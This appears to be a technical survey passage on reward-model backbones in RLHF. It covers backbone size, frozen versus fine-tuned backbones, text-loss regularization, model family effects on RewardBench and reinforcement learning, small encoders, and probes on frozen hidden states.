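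In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses of all three. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives several reasons for not using a 175-billion-parameter reward model. It might have predicted the labels better, but its training was less stable, and it would have greatly increased the computation needed for reinforcement learning. The instability was also a problem for the value function, a second network that estimates during reinforcement learning how much reward to expect, because the reward model served as its starting point. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward model produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

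The largest InstructGPT policy was about 29 times the size of its reward model. Judging a response apparently did not require as large a model as writing one, at least for the prompts and labelers used in that study.

### How much of the backbone to train

Freezing the backbone and training only the head, as Böhm and colleagues did with BERT, takes the least compute. The hidden states then stay the same as they were after pretraining. At the other extreme, full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and takes much more memory.

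As a compromise, low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave each large weight matrix W frozen and add a trainable correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with B 32 columns wide and A 32 rows high, the correction has 262,144 trainable weights, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. The hidden states can still change, but only through corrections of this limited form.

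Yang and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned backbones using Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with adapters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. The training pairs came from the Unified-Feedback dataset, while the other two test sets contain different kinds of prompts and responses. The rows with a text loss show a separate method, described below.

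| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
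| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Even with a frozen backbone, accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the hidden states already contain information about which response people will prefer. But fifty times as many labels raise accuracy on Unified-Feedback only from 62.2% to 63.8%. Since the head here had an extra layer and was not limited to a weighted sum, the bottleneck seems to be the hidden states themselves. With fine-tuning, the same increase in data adds 6 points. Pretraining supplies much of what the scorer needs, but not in a form that a small head can fully use, which helps explain why developers don't just put a head on a frozen language model.

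Fine-tuning also risks overfitting, because a network with billions of parameters can memorize tens of thousands of labels. Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues went through the labels only once. For InstructGPT, changing the learning rate (the size of each correction) by up to 50% made little difference, but repeated passes quickly made the reward model worse on new comparisons. Repeated passes seem to do less harm with adapters. Yang and colleagues made two passes when they trained adapters, but only one when they trained all the weights. With adapters, the loss on held-out pairs had stopped falling by the end of the second pass.

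### Keeping the language in the hidden states

Fine-tuning can also damage the representations that made the backbone useful. Training can raise a response's score by changing w or by moving the response's hidden state in the direction of w. Because w starts out random, the first updates push the hidden states in an arbitrary direction, away from what the model learned in pretraining. Earlier research had found this effect in image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues looked for it in reward models.

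The evidence that fine-tuning can do damage comes from the result with 8,000 training pairs. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on data like the training data, but the fine-tuned model scored almost 4 points below the frozen one on HHH-Alignment. The two were level on MT-Bench, so the evidence is suggestive but thin. With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning beat the frozen backbone on all three test sets.

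Their remedy resembles the second loss that Askell and colleagues had used. They keep the original output layer next to the new reward head, so that both read the same hidden states, and train on

total loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss.

The text loss is low when the output layer gives the chosen response a high probability. If the hidden states drift too far from representing text, the chosen responses become hard to predict and the total loss rises. The text loss is multiplied by α, which is only 0.01, or 0.001 when the head is a single row of weights. In the paper's tests, leaving out the text loss or raising α to 0.1 made the reward model less accurate on unfamiliar data.

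The gains in the table are largest on HHH-Alignment. The method also worked with larger backbones. On RewardBench, it raised the score of a reward model built from Mistral 7B from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 training pairs, above the 76.3 that ordinary training reached with 400,000. The Llama 3 8B reward model, with all its weights trained, scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an earlier one with the same backbone and data.

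Yang and colleagues tested whether the text loss helps simply because it gives the model extra practice on good responses. They computed the loss on general pretraining text instead. With 400,000 pairs, the results were about as good as with the chosen responses. With 40,000, the gain on HHH-Alignment was only half as large, although the gain on MT-Bench was nearly the same. Preserving general language ability therefore seems to account for much of the benefit, while practice on the chosen responses seems to add some when there are few labels.

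The difference also appeared in reinforcement learning. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the policy trained with the new reward model 68 times and the policy trained with an ordinary one 27 times. The ordinary reward model might have done better if these runs had included a KL penalty, the usual protection against drift.

### Current practice and convenience

The basic method has changed little since 2020. Yang and colleagues describe the common practice as adding a randomly initialized reward head to a pretrained or supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, and in 2026 Hasanaliyev and colleagues still called fine-tuned large language models the usual choice. Some developers now omit the head and take the score from the model's own text or probabilities.

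Habit and convenience also favor this recipe, whether or not semantic understanding does. The backbone already exists, and training it further takes far less computation than building it. Meta used up to 16,000 high-end graphics processors (GPUs) at a time to pretrain its largest Llama 3 model, whereas Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 pairs in about 94 GPU hours, or four days on a single GPU. The software also exists. Yang and colleagues built their ordinary reward models with a standard class from Hugging Face's code library, which attaches the randomly initialized head automatically.

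Using the same family of models for the policy and the reward model simplifies reinforcement learning as well. All the InstructGPT models shared one architecture and one tokenizer, so they could run on the same code, and the reward model could take the policy's tokens as input without conversion. A shared tokenizer also makes it easy to turn the reward model into a value function, which has to estimate a value at each token of the policy's response.

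A reward model that starts from the SFT model has also already learned the format of the prompts and the kind of response the policy writes, but it is less clear how much this helps. OpenAI's final reward model for InstructGPT started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

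## How much the choice of backbone changes the reward model

OpenAI found little difference between the starting points it tried for InstructGPT's reward model, but all of them were versions of GPT-3. Developers can now choose from dozens of open models that differ in size, pretraining data and prior fine-tuning. If a reward model's judgment comes largely from its backbone, different backbones fine-tuned on the same preference data should produce noticeably different reward models, and a backbone that is good at mathematics should produce a reward model that is good at judging mathematics.

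### Forty backbones and one dataset

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench's leaderboard had a Llama 3 backbone. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 was a good default. They fine-tuned 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a small dataset of human judgments, and tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone.

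They did this in two ways. One used the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. The other used ratings, in which people grade each response on several qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. A head with one output per quality learns to predict the grades, and a weighted sum of the predictions is the score. The table compares the Llama 3 backbone in each size group with the best backbone in that group, by average RewardBench score.

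| Size | Trained on | Llama 3 backbone | Best backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Pairs | 55.6 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) |
| Under 3 billion | Ratings | 67.8 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) |
| 3 to 6 billion | Pairs | 56.9 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) |
| 3 to 6 billion | Ratings | 77.7 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) |
| Over 6 billion | Pairs | 68.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) |
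| Over 6 billion | Ratings | 83.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) |

Changing the backbone changed scores by 3 to 14 points. The largest gap is partly due to size, since Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B. But Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is only slightly larger than the Llama model, also beat it by 11 points with preference pairs.

The training method mattered even more for some backbones. Llama 3.2 3B scored 21 points higher when trained on ratings instead of pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training was less stable on this dataset and overfitted more, and several 7-billion-parameter backbones scored below 59, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. The gaps in the "Pairs" rows therefore partly reflect how much this instability and overfitting affected each backbone. The gaps of 3 to 11 points in the ratings results are probably a better measure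 of how the backbones themselves differ.

Labeling errors in RewardBench don't seem to explain the differences. Three doctoral students relabeled 50 of the pairs that the ten best reward models most often got wrong, and their majority vote agreed with the benchmark's label 98% of the time.

A backbone can improve without getting larger, as three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models show. Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are almost the same size, but Alibaba pretrained them on about 4, 7 and 18 trillion tokens. When trained with ratings, their reward models scored 75.2, 81.0 and 86.5. The later models also had better fine-tuning, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement. Across model families, more tokens did not always mean a higher score. Gemma 2 9B scored highest of all after 8 trillion tokens, about half as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

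The content of the pretraining data may matter too. Companies rarely publish this data, so Ahrabian and colleagues estimated its makeup from how well each model predicted a million documents from five sources, including code, books and Wikipedia. They had already built a formula to predict a backbone's RewardBench score from its size and its results on two coding tests, a test of toxic language and a test of instruction following. Adding the pretraining data estimates cut the formula's average error from 3.2 points to 1.7. Some of this improvement could be chance, because the formula was fitted to only 40 models.

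### What the backbone learned after pretraining

All 40 were chat models, already fine-tuned by their developers to answer questions. To see how much this helps, Ahrabian and colleagues also made a reward model from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with others built from the same network after further training. Meta's chat version is called Instruct. The Allen Institute for AI trained its version, Tulu 3, in three stages and published the model after each one. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives RewardBench scores for reward models trained on ratings.

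| Backbone | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 80.2 | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |

The pretrained model was already as good as the others at easy chat pairs, so recognizing that one answer is clearly better written or more relevant evidently requires little more than pretraining and a small set of ratings. On Chat Hard, however, where many rejected responses answer a slightly different question, the pretrained model barely beat guessing. Supervised fine-tuning trains a network to follow instructions, so it plausibly also teaches the network to represent whether a response has followed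 them.

The 20-point gain on Safety probably has a different explanation. When to refuse is partly a convention that developers decide on, and web text doesn't follow it consistently. Ratings of correctness and coherence also contain little information about it, so a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 would have to get most of its sense of when to refuse from a backbone that had already learned it.

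These results could mean either that pretraining does not supply such judgments or that a small dataset is not enough to bring them out. Another study, which used much more data, supports the second explanation.

### The same comparison with more data

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. The largest training set had about 350,000 pairs: 270,000 from the Tulu 3 project, labeled by GPT-4o, and 80,000 from Skywork, a collection drawn from existing preference datasets. For each backbone, the table shows the best reward model trained on data from both sources. Guessing would score 25 in every column except Ties.

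| Backbone | Average | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 36.2 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 38.8 | 64.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 68.7 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 40.0 | 62.8 |
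| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 36.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 87.6 |

With this much data, the pretrained Llama model did well at the judgments it had failed at before. It scored 83.2 on Focus, whose wrong responses resemble those in Chat Hard, and 82.7 on Safety, even though it had to pick the right response out of four. The loss and the test questions also differed, but such a large improvement suggests that the model had learned most of what these judgments require during pretraining. Earlier fine-tuning and a larger preference dataset seem to be partly interchangeable ways of getting the reward model to use that knowledge.

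Chat and pretrained backbones are not fully interchangeable, since the chat versions averaged 5 to 8 points more, with some of the largest gains on Ties.

The two studies appear to disagree about Tulu 3's later training stages. Between SFT and the final model, the average score fell from 84.2 to 80.2 on RewardBench in the first study, but rose slightly, from 68.2 to 68.7, on RewardBench 2 in the second. Much of the disagreement comes from what the benchmarks contain. On both, the later stages lowered the scores for safety and for spotting responses that miss the question. Almost half of the fall on RewardBench came from its reasoning section, where more than two-thirds of the pairs are about code. RewardBench 2 has no code section, and its scores for factuality, mathematics and ties rose enough to offset the losses.

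The training data probably contributed too. The second study used the Tulu pairs, which the institute had already used to train Tulu 3 in its DPO stage. Backbones from after that stage had therefore already been trained on the reward model's data, and this could have made up for other losses. HelpSteer2 had no such overlap.

Llama Instruct's rank among the backbones depends on the training method. It scored one point below the SFT version of Tulu 3 when trained on ratings, but with preference pairs it led all three Tulu versions in both studies, by at least 6 points on RewardBench and 4 on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning on the SFT version of Tulu 3, so Llama's lead is unlikely to come from extra tuning.

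### Abilities that carry over

A backbone's own strengths show most clearly in mathematics, where Qwen2.5 is known to be strong. The reward model built from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct chose the correct solution for 71.6% of the math prompts, compared with 69.9% for the one built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has about nine times as many parameters. That lead is only 3 of the 183 questions. The two small pretrained models provide stronger evidence, because Qwen got 13 more questions right than Llama after both were fine-tuned on identical pairs. Since neither had gone through its developer's chat training, the difference must have come from pretraining.

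A reward model can also inherit a weakness from its backbone. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had the lowest Safety score of the seven, 10 points below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although both learned from the same examples of good and bad refusals.

Reward models that judge images as well as text also inherit abilities from their backbones. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained several image-and-text backbones on the same preference data. On a benchmark with images, Qwen2.5-VL 7B ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly and InternVL3 8B ranked 83.7%. On the text-only RewardBench the order was reversed, with the Qwen model scoring 75.8 and InternVL3 scoring 84.0. The researchers also found that when models were trained on the same text pairs, ordinary language models judged text better than an image-capable model of about the same size.

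In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the choice of backbone and the choice of data mattered about equally. Among small models trained on both the Tulu and Skywork pairs, changing the backbone moved the average score by up to 8 points. Training on both datasets instead of only the Tulu pairs added almost 10 points with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as the backbone and 3 points with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Tulu pairs gave better results on factuality, and the Skywork pairs on safety.

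Reward models also inherit a mild preference for their own relatives. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight chat models and had each reward model rank them. Reward models built from Tulu 3 ranked the Tulu responses higher than other reward models did, and the Llama and Qwen families behaved in the same way. This held whichever preference data the reward models had learned from. It's a reason to include responses from many different models in a benchmark, as RewardBench 2 does. (Backbones also pass on differences in values, which is a separate matter.)

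### A high score can fail in reinforcement learning

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87. But when Malik and colleagues used reward models to train a policy, the choice of backbone had an effect that no benchmark had predicted. They started with Tulu 3 8B after SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before reinforcement learning. The table shows five of their 17 reward models. The best-of-N and reinforcement learning columns use different sets of tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

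| Reward model's backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model in the last row had the best benchmark score and the best results when choosing between finished responses, yet the policy trained with it hardly improved. A reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark, but shared the policy's backbone, raised the policy's average by more than 6 points. Both backbones descend from Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer. They differ only in how Meta and the Allen Institute trained them after pretraining.

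The evidence comes from three reward models with one foreign backbone and one policy. Malik and colleagues still saw the gap when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, so an unlucky penalty setting is not the cause. One possible explanation, which these runs don't test, is that best-of-N only uses the reward model to rank responses that the original policy would write anyway, while reinforcement learning keeps pushing the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward model with a different history may favor features that this policy can exaggerate without giving better answers.

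Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a backbone from their own policy's family, instead of taking the top model from a leaderboard. Using a language model from the same family may therefore also affect how well the training works, although in the InstructGPT project it looked like a matter of convenience.

### How large the backbone has to be

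Larger backbones usually make better reward models, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. Ahrabian and colleagues' results for four Qwen2.5 models show where the gains come from. Alibaba pretrained all four on about 18 trillion tokens, so they differ mainly in size.

| Backbone | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0 | 89.9 | 45.6 | 51.9 | 48.4 |
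| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.6 | 92.7 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.8 | 92.7 | 63.4 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 94.7 | 72.8 | 87.8 | 90.7 |

A reward model with a backbone of half a billion parameters could judge the easy chat pairs, but scored at about chance level on everything else. Most of the improvement in safety and reasoning came with the step to 1.5 billion parameters, while Chat Hard scores kept improving with each increase in size.

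Increasing the backbone's size beyond 8 billion parameters improved RewardBench 2 scores modestly. Moving from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the 70-billion-parameter version raised the average from 72.8 to 76.1, and the same change in size with Tulu 3 after SFT raised it from 68.2 to 72.2. By comparison, switching from the pretrained Llama 8B to the Instruct version of the same size added 7.9 points. A developer with limited computing power would apparently do better with a well-trained small backbone than a poorly matched large one.

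In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backbone size on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, extending Askell and colleagues' 2021 idea of training on votes from public forums. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test sets.

On adversarial tests, where the rejected response contains a planted error or strays from the question, the loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size. On objective tests, which cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge and following exact instructions, the larger models improved on more tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all. On subjective tests, which record what particular people or AI judges liked, neither more data nor a larger backbone consistently improved results.

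Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains the last result. During training, their models became more neutral about length and richness of presentation, while some of the judges used for the subjective tests kept favoring longer and richer responses. If they are right, a larger backbone can get better at assessing content without agreeing more with those judges.

They also found that the subject of the preference data mattered surprisingly little. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from all of Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench. One trained on the same number of pairs from its mathematics board alone scored 83.3, and the two were level on general human preferences. Votes on mathematical answers cannot teach a model how to judge cooking advice, so the labels must have taught something general about what makes an answer good, and the backbone must already have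 had the knowledge needed to apply it to other subjects.

The effect of size is less clear for image-capable backbones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling up brings diminishing returns and that models under 10 billion parameters are often sufficient. Their benchmarks with images support this, since Qwen2.5-VL improved only from 80.2 to 81.1 between 7 and 32 billion parameters. But the same increase in size raised its RewardBench score from 75.8 to 83.4, so the larger backbone still helped considerably with judging text.

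### Small encoders

The models discussed so far in this section are built to generate text, and they read from left to right. An encoder such as BERT can also serve as the backbone, since scoring a response doesn't require the ability to write one. Such encoders learn by filling in hidden words, and each word's vector can draw on the text on both sides of it. They are often much smaller than generative models.

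Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder with 150 or 400 million parameters. The input contains an instruction, two responses and a sentence saying that the better option is choice "[MASK]", and the encoder fills in the number. A conventional classification head worked less well. Three 400-million-parameter models, one each for chat, reasoning and safety, together scored 86.4 on RewardBench, compared with 91.0 for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. On reasoning, the small model scored slightly higher than the large one, 91.2 to 90.6.

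That comparison favors the encoders because each one takes both responses as input at once, while an ordinary reward model scores each response separately. An encoder used this way picks the better of two responses but doesn't score a single response. The encoders also benefit when the right specialist for a question is known in advance. When Pan trained one 400-million-parameter model on all the data, it scored 75.6, below the 78.4 reached by three 150-million-parameter specialists.

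Chat was the encoder's weakest area, at 78.8 against 89.7 for the large model. The generative models, by contrast, scored highest on easy chat, although Pan's chat figure also includes the hard pairs. Pan suspects that the large model benefited from its earlier chat training. Fine-tuning the encoder on conversations before training it on preferences raised its chat score to 83.9, in line with Llama 3.1 8B's gains from the same kind of training.

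How good a small encoder looks as a reward model depends heavily on the test. OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, released a reward model built from DeBERTa, an encoder with about 400 million parameters. Pan lists its RewardBench score as only 64.9 and its reasoning score as 38.5, which is worse than guessing. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), the same model came first among ten on Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments on helpful and harmless responses. It ranked 72% of the response pairs correctly, compared with 70% and 69% for two reward models with about 7 billion parameters.

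Several of the ten models had already been trained as reward models on different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the backbone. The models also had not reached the limit set by disagreement between people. When Oprea and Bâra added four simple measurements to the input (the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt), the DeBERTa model reached 83% and the two large ones 79% and 78%. The measurements apparently supplied information in the text that all three models had missed.

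Encoders may also have an advantage in comparing meanings. *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (2025) reports that encoders given an explanation as extra input did better than generative models at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Reward models built this way gave more stable rewards than language models that write out their judgments. So a pretrained backbone can be useful even if it can't generate text or doesn't have many billions of parameters. A small encoder can be enough for a narrow task, but there is much weaker evidence that a single small model can judge every kind of response.

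### Starting from random parameters

All these experiments compare one pretrained backbone with another. Neither Ahrabian and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network of the same design on the same preference data. Their results therefore show how much the kind of pretraining matters, but don't directly measure how much worse a reward model would be without pretraining.

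Qwen2.5 0.5B, one of the weakest backbones, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and still did no better than chance on three of RewardBench's four sections after fine-tuning on ratings. A network with no pretraining on English would be unlikely to do better with the same small dataset. With millions of preference pairs, the outcome is harder to predict.

Such a network could still score above 50%, for instance by learning to count tokens. Length alone predicted users' choices better than chance in the data that Chang and colleagues used. Accuracy above 50% on human preferences is therefore weak evidence that a model's scores draw on pretrained knowledge. Tests made harder by planted errors or off-topic answers are more convincing, because superficial features help less.

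Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict a policy's average score from the prompt alone, and they expect this is because the reward model is built from a pretrained language model. Training the same network from random parameters would also help test this explanation. If they are right, the scores should become less predictable from the prompt, or not predictable at all.

One of Malik and colleagues' controls separates the backbone's contribution from that of the labels. They trained some reward models on flipped preferences, with the worse response labeled as the better one. The lowest-scoring one got 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below the 25 expected from guessing. To be wrong so consistently, it had to be able to tell good responses from bad ones. Its backbone was the same SFT version of Tulu 3 used for some of the successful reward models, and the flipped labels had only reversed which responses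 it scored higher.

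## Evidence that the score draws on the backbone's representation of meaning

Newer and larger language models make better reward models, but they also tend to be better at almost everything else, including recalling facts, writing code and following instructions. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show which of these abilities the score depends on. If the usual explanation is right, the backbone's ability to represent the meaning of a text should matter most.

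### Deciding what follows from a sentence

Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If "Nobody at the table finished the soup" is true, then "There was soup left over" is true, "The soup was too salty" may or may not be true, and "Somebody at the table finished the soup" is false. The false sentence differs from the original by one word, while the true one shares only the word "soup" with it. The task therefore requires sensitivity to small changes in wording that alter the meaning and invariance to large changes that don't, and a good score needs both.

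Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models from 40 backbones and checked how closely the backbones' scores on 33 common benchmarks correlated with the reward models' scores on RewardBench. Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more. ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, had the most consistent correlation across RewardBench's sections.

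We would expect this result whether reward models depend on understanding or on general capability. A backbone that is good at inference is usually good at other things, and most of the 33 benchmarks correlated significantly with the quality of the reward models. ANLI scores were also poor at identifying the very best backbones, although no other single benchmark did better.

Ahrabian and colleagues' fitting method dropped ANLI from their formula for predicting RewardBench scores. The method removes benchmarks that add little to the others, so ANLI added little useful information once the other measurements were known. Inference could still matter, because the formula keeps a test of instruction following, and following instructions requires understanding them. A better test of whether it does would compare backbones that are equally capable in general and differ mainly in inference.

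In *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues compared a model's confidence that one sentence follows from another with its confidence in choosing the preferred answer, using individual problems rather than whole models. Each measure accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in the other (R²), and they concluded that comprehension plays a decisive role in reward modeling.

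The experiment cannot support that conclusion. Both measurements used the same set of inference problems, e-SNLI, and the researchers defined "entailment", the label for a sentence that follows from another, as the preferred answer. Asking which answer was preferred was therefore almost the same as asking whether one sentence followed from the other. The close match shows that the models answered two versions of the same question consistently, but it is not evidence about which chatbot responses people prefer.

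Their reinforcement learning results are more informative, because the prompts came from ordinary conversation and summarization. They trained policies with eight language models as judges, four of which also received an explanation as input. GPT-4o compared each policy's responses with the SFT model's. The table gives each judge's accuracy on e-SNLI and the percentage of comparisons that its policy won, excluding ties.

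| Judge | e-SNLI | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.8 | 51.1 | 60.8 | 86.7 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 | 53.1 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 | 55.2 | 71.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.7 | 55.6 | 68.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with explanation | 72.1 | 59.6 | 75.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with explanation | 78.1 | 57.7 | 74.6 | 91.3 |
| BERT with explanation | 90.2 | 60.7 | 77.3 | 95.6 |
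| DeBERTa with explanation | 92.3 | 61.0 | 79.7 | 93.6 |

Judges that were better at inference nearly always produced better policies, and here the two were measured separately. But the comparison covers only four designs, each tried with two models, and the designs differ in more than inference. An explanation can reveal the answer to an inference problem, and it may help a judge of chatbot responses for other reasons. The gains also shrink among the best judges. Between Qwen2.5 and DeBERTa, both with explanations, accuracy on e-SNLI rises by 14 points and the win rate for helpfulness by about 3.

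### What a small head can read from a frozen model

Another approach is to leave the backbone unchanged and train only a small model, called a probe, on its hidden states. If a simple probe can pick out good responses, the hidden states must already contain information that distinguishes them from bad ones. Yang, Ding and colleagues in effect ran such a test with a frozen Gemma 2B.

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on Gemma 2B with fully trained reward models. The frozen Gemma 2B turned each text into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a network with fewer than 600,000 parameters was trained on 500 to 10,000 preference pairs to score these vectors. On prompts about harmlessness, the probes matched reward models made by fine-tuning Gemma 2B. On prompts about helpfulness, they fell behind because fine-tuning gained more from additional and more accurate labels.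 When labels were scarce or very noisy, the probes did as well or better. They also beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting, so Gemma 2B's representation was more useful for scoring, even frozen, than the representation of a weaker model that had been fine-tuned for the task.

The labels in this study came from existing reward models, with errors added to 5–45% of the labels. The probes therefore learned to predict what another fine-tuned language model scores highly, which may be easier to find in hidden states than what people like.

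Human choices seem harder to predict. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested probes on a frozen model with 2.6 billion parameters, using Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments. After training on 32,000 pairs of replies, a linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of new pairs, and a small nonlinear network did so in 64.9%. Picking the longer reply was right only 51.8% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the probes' accuracy.

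Two 7-billion-parameter reward models in Oprea and Bâra's study correctly ranked 69% and 70% of the pairs in the same dataset. The comparison is rough because those models were larger and the test pairs may have differed. Still, a frozen model's hidden states seem to contain a good part of the information a trained reward model uses on this dataset.

A probe's accuracy can overstate what it has found. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a more elaborate scorer that compares two replies, but the test had always shown the preferred reply first, and the scorer had learned to favor whichever came first. When Kirin reversed the order, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Averaging over both orders gives 64.7%, close to the result for the small network that scores each reply separately.

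Even a perfect representation would not bring these figures to 100%, because people disagree. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, take the part of a reward model's loss that exact knowledge of people's preferences would remove, and split it in two:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from responses that people can tell apart but that have the same representation. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of two-thirds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each winner would need a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69, for a total of 2.08. But

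(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

for any scores. A coarser representation that gives A and C the same vector hides this conflict, at the price of predicting an even split between A and C. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. With enough data, a flexible head could simply ignore detail that it doesn't need, so this result probably depends on how the heads were trained. But it is a reason not to assume that a richer representation of meaning always gives a better score.

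### Evidence from images

Image models allow a similar test. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) froze Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a model that generates images from text, and trained a head on it to predict which of two images people would prefer for a given prompt. The head was right for 72.3% of pairs on one benchmark, compared with 77.6% when they also fine-tuned the generator. The gap was wider on another benchmark, where the figures were 57.5% and 67.0%. In learning to generate images, the network had evidently learned much of what it needs to judge them, though fine-tuning still helped, as it does with text.

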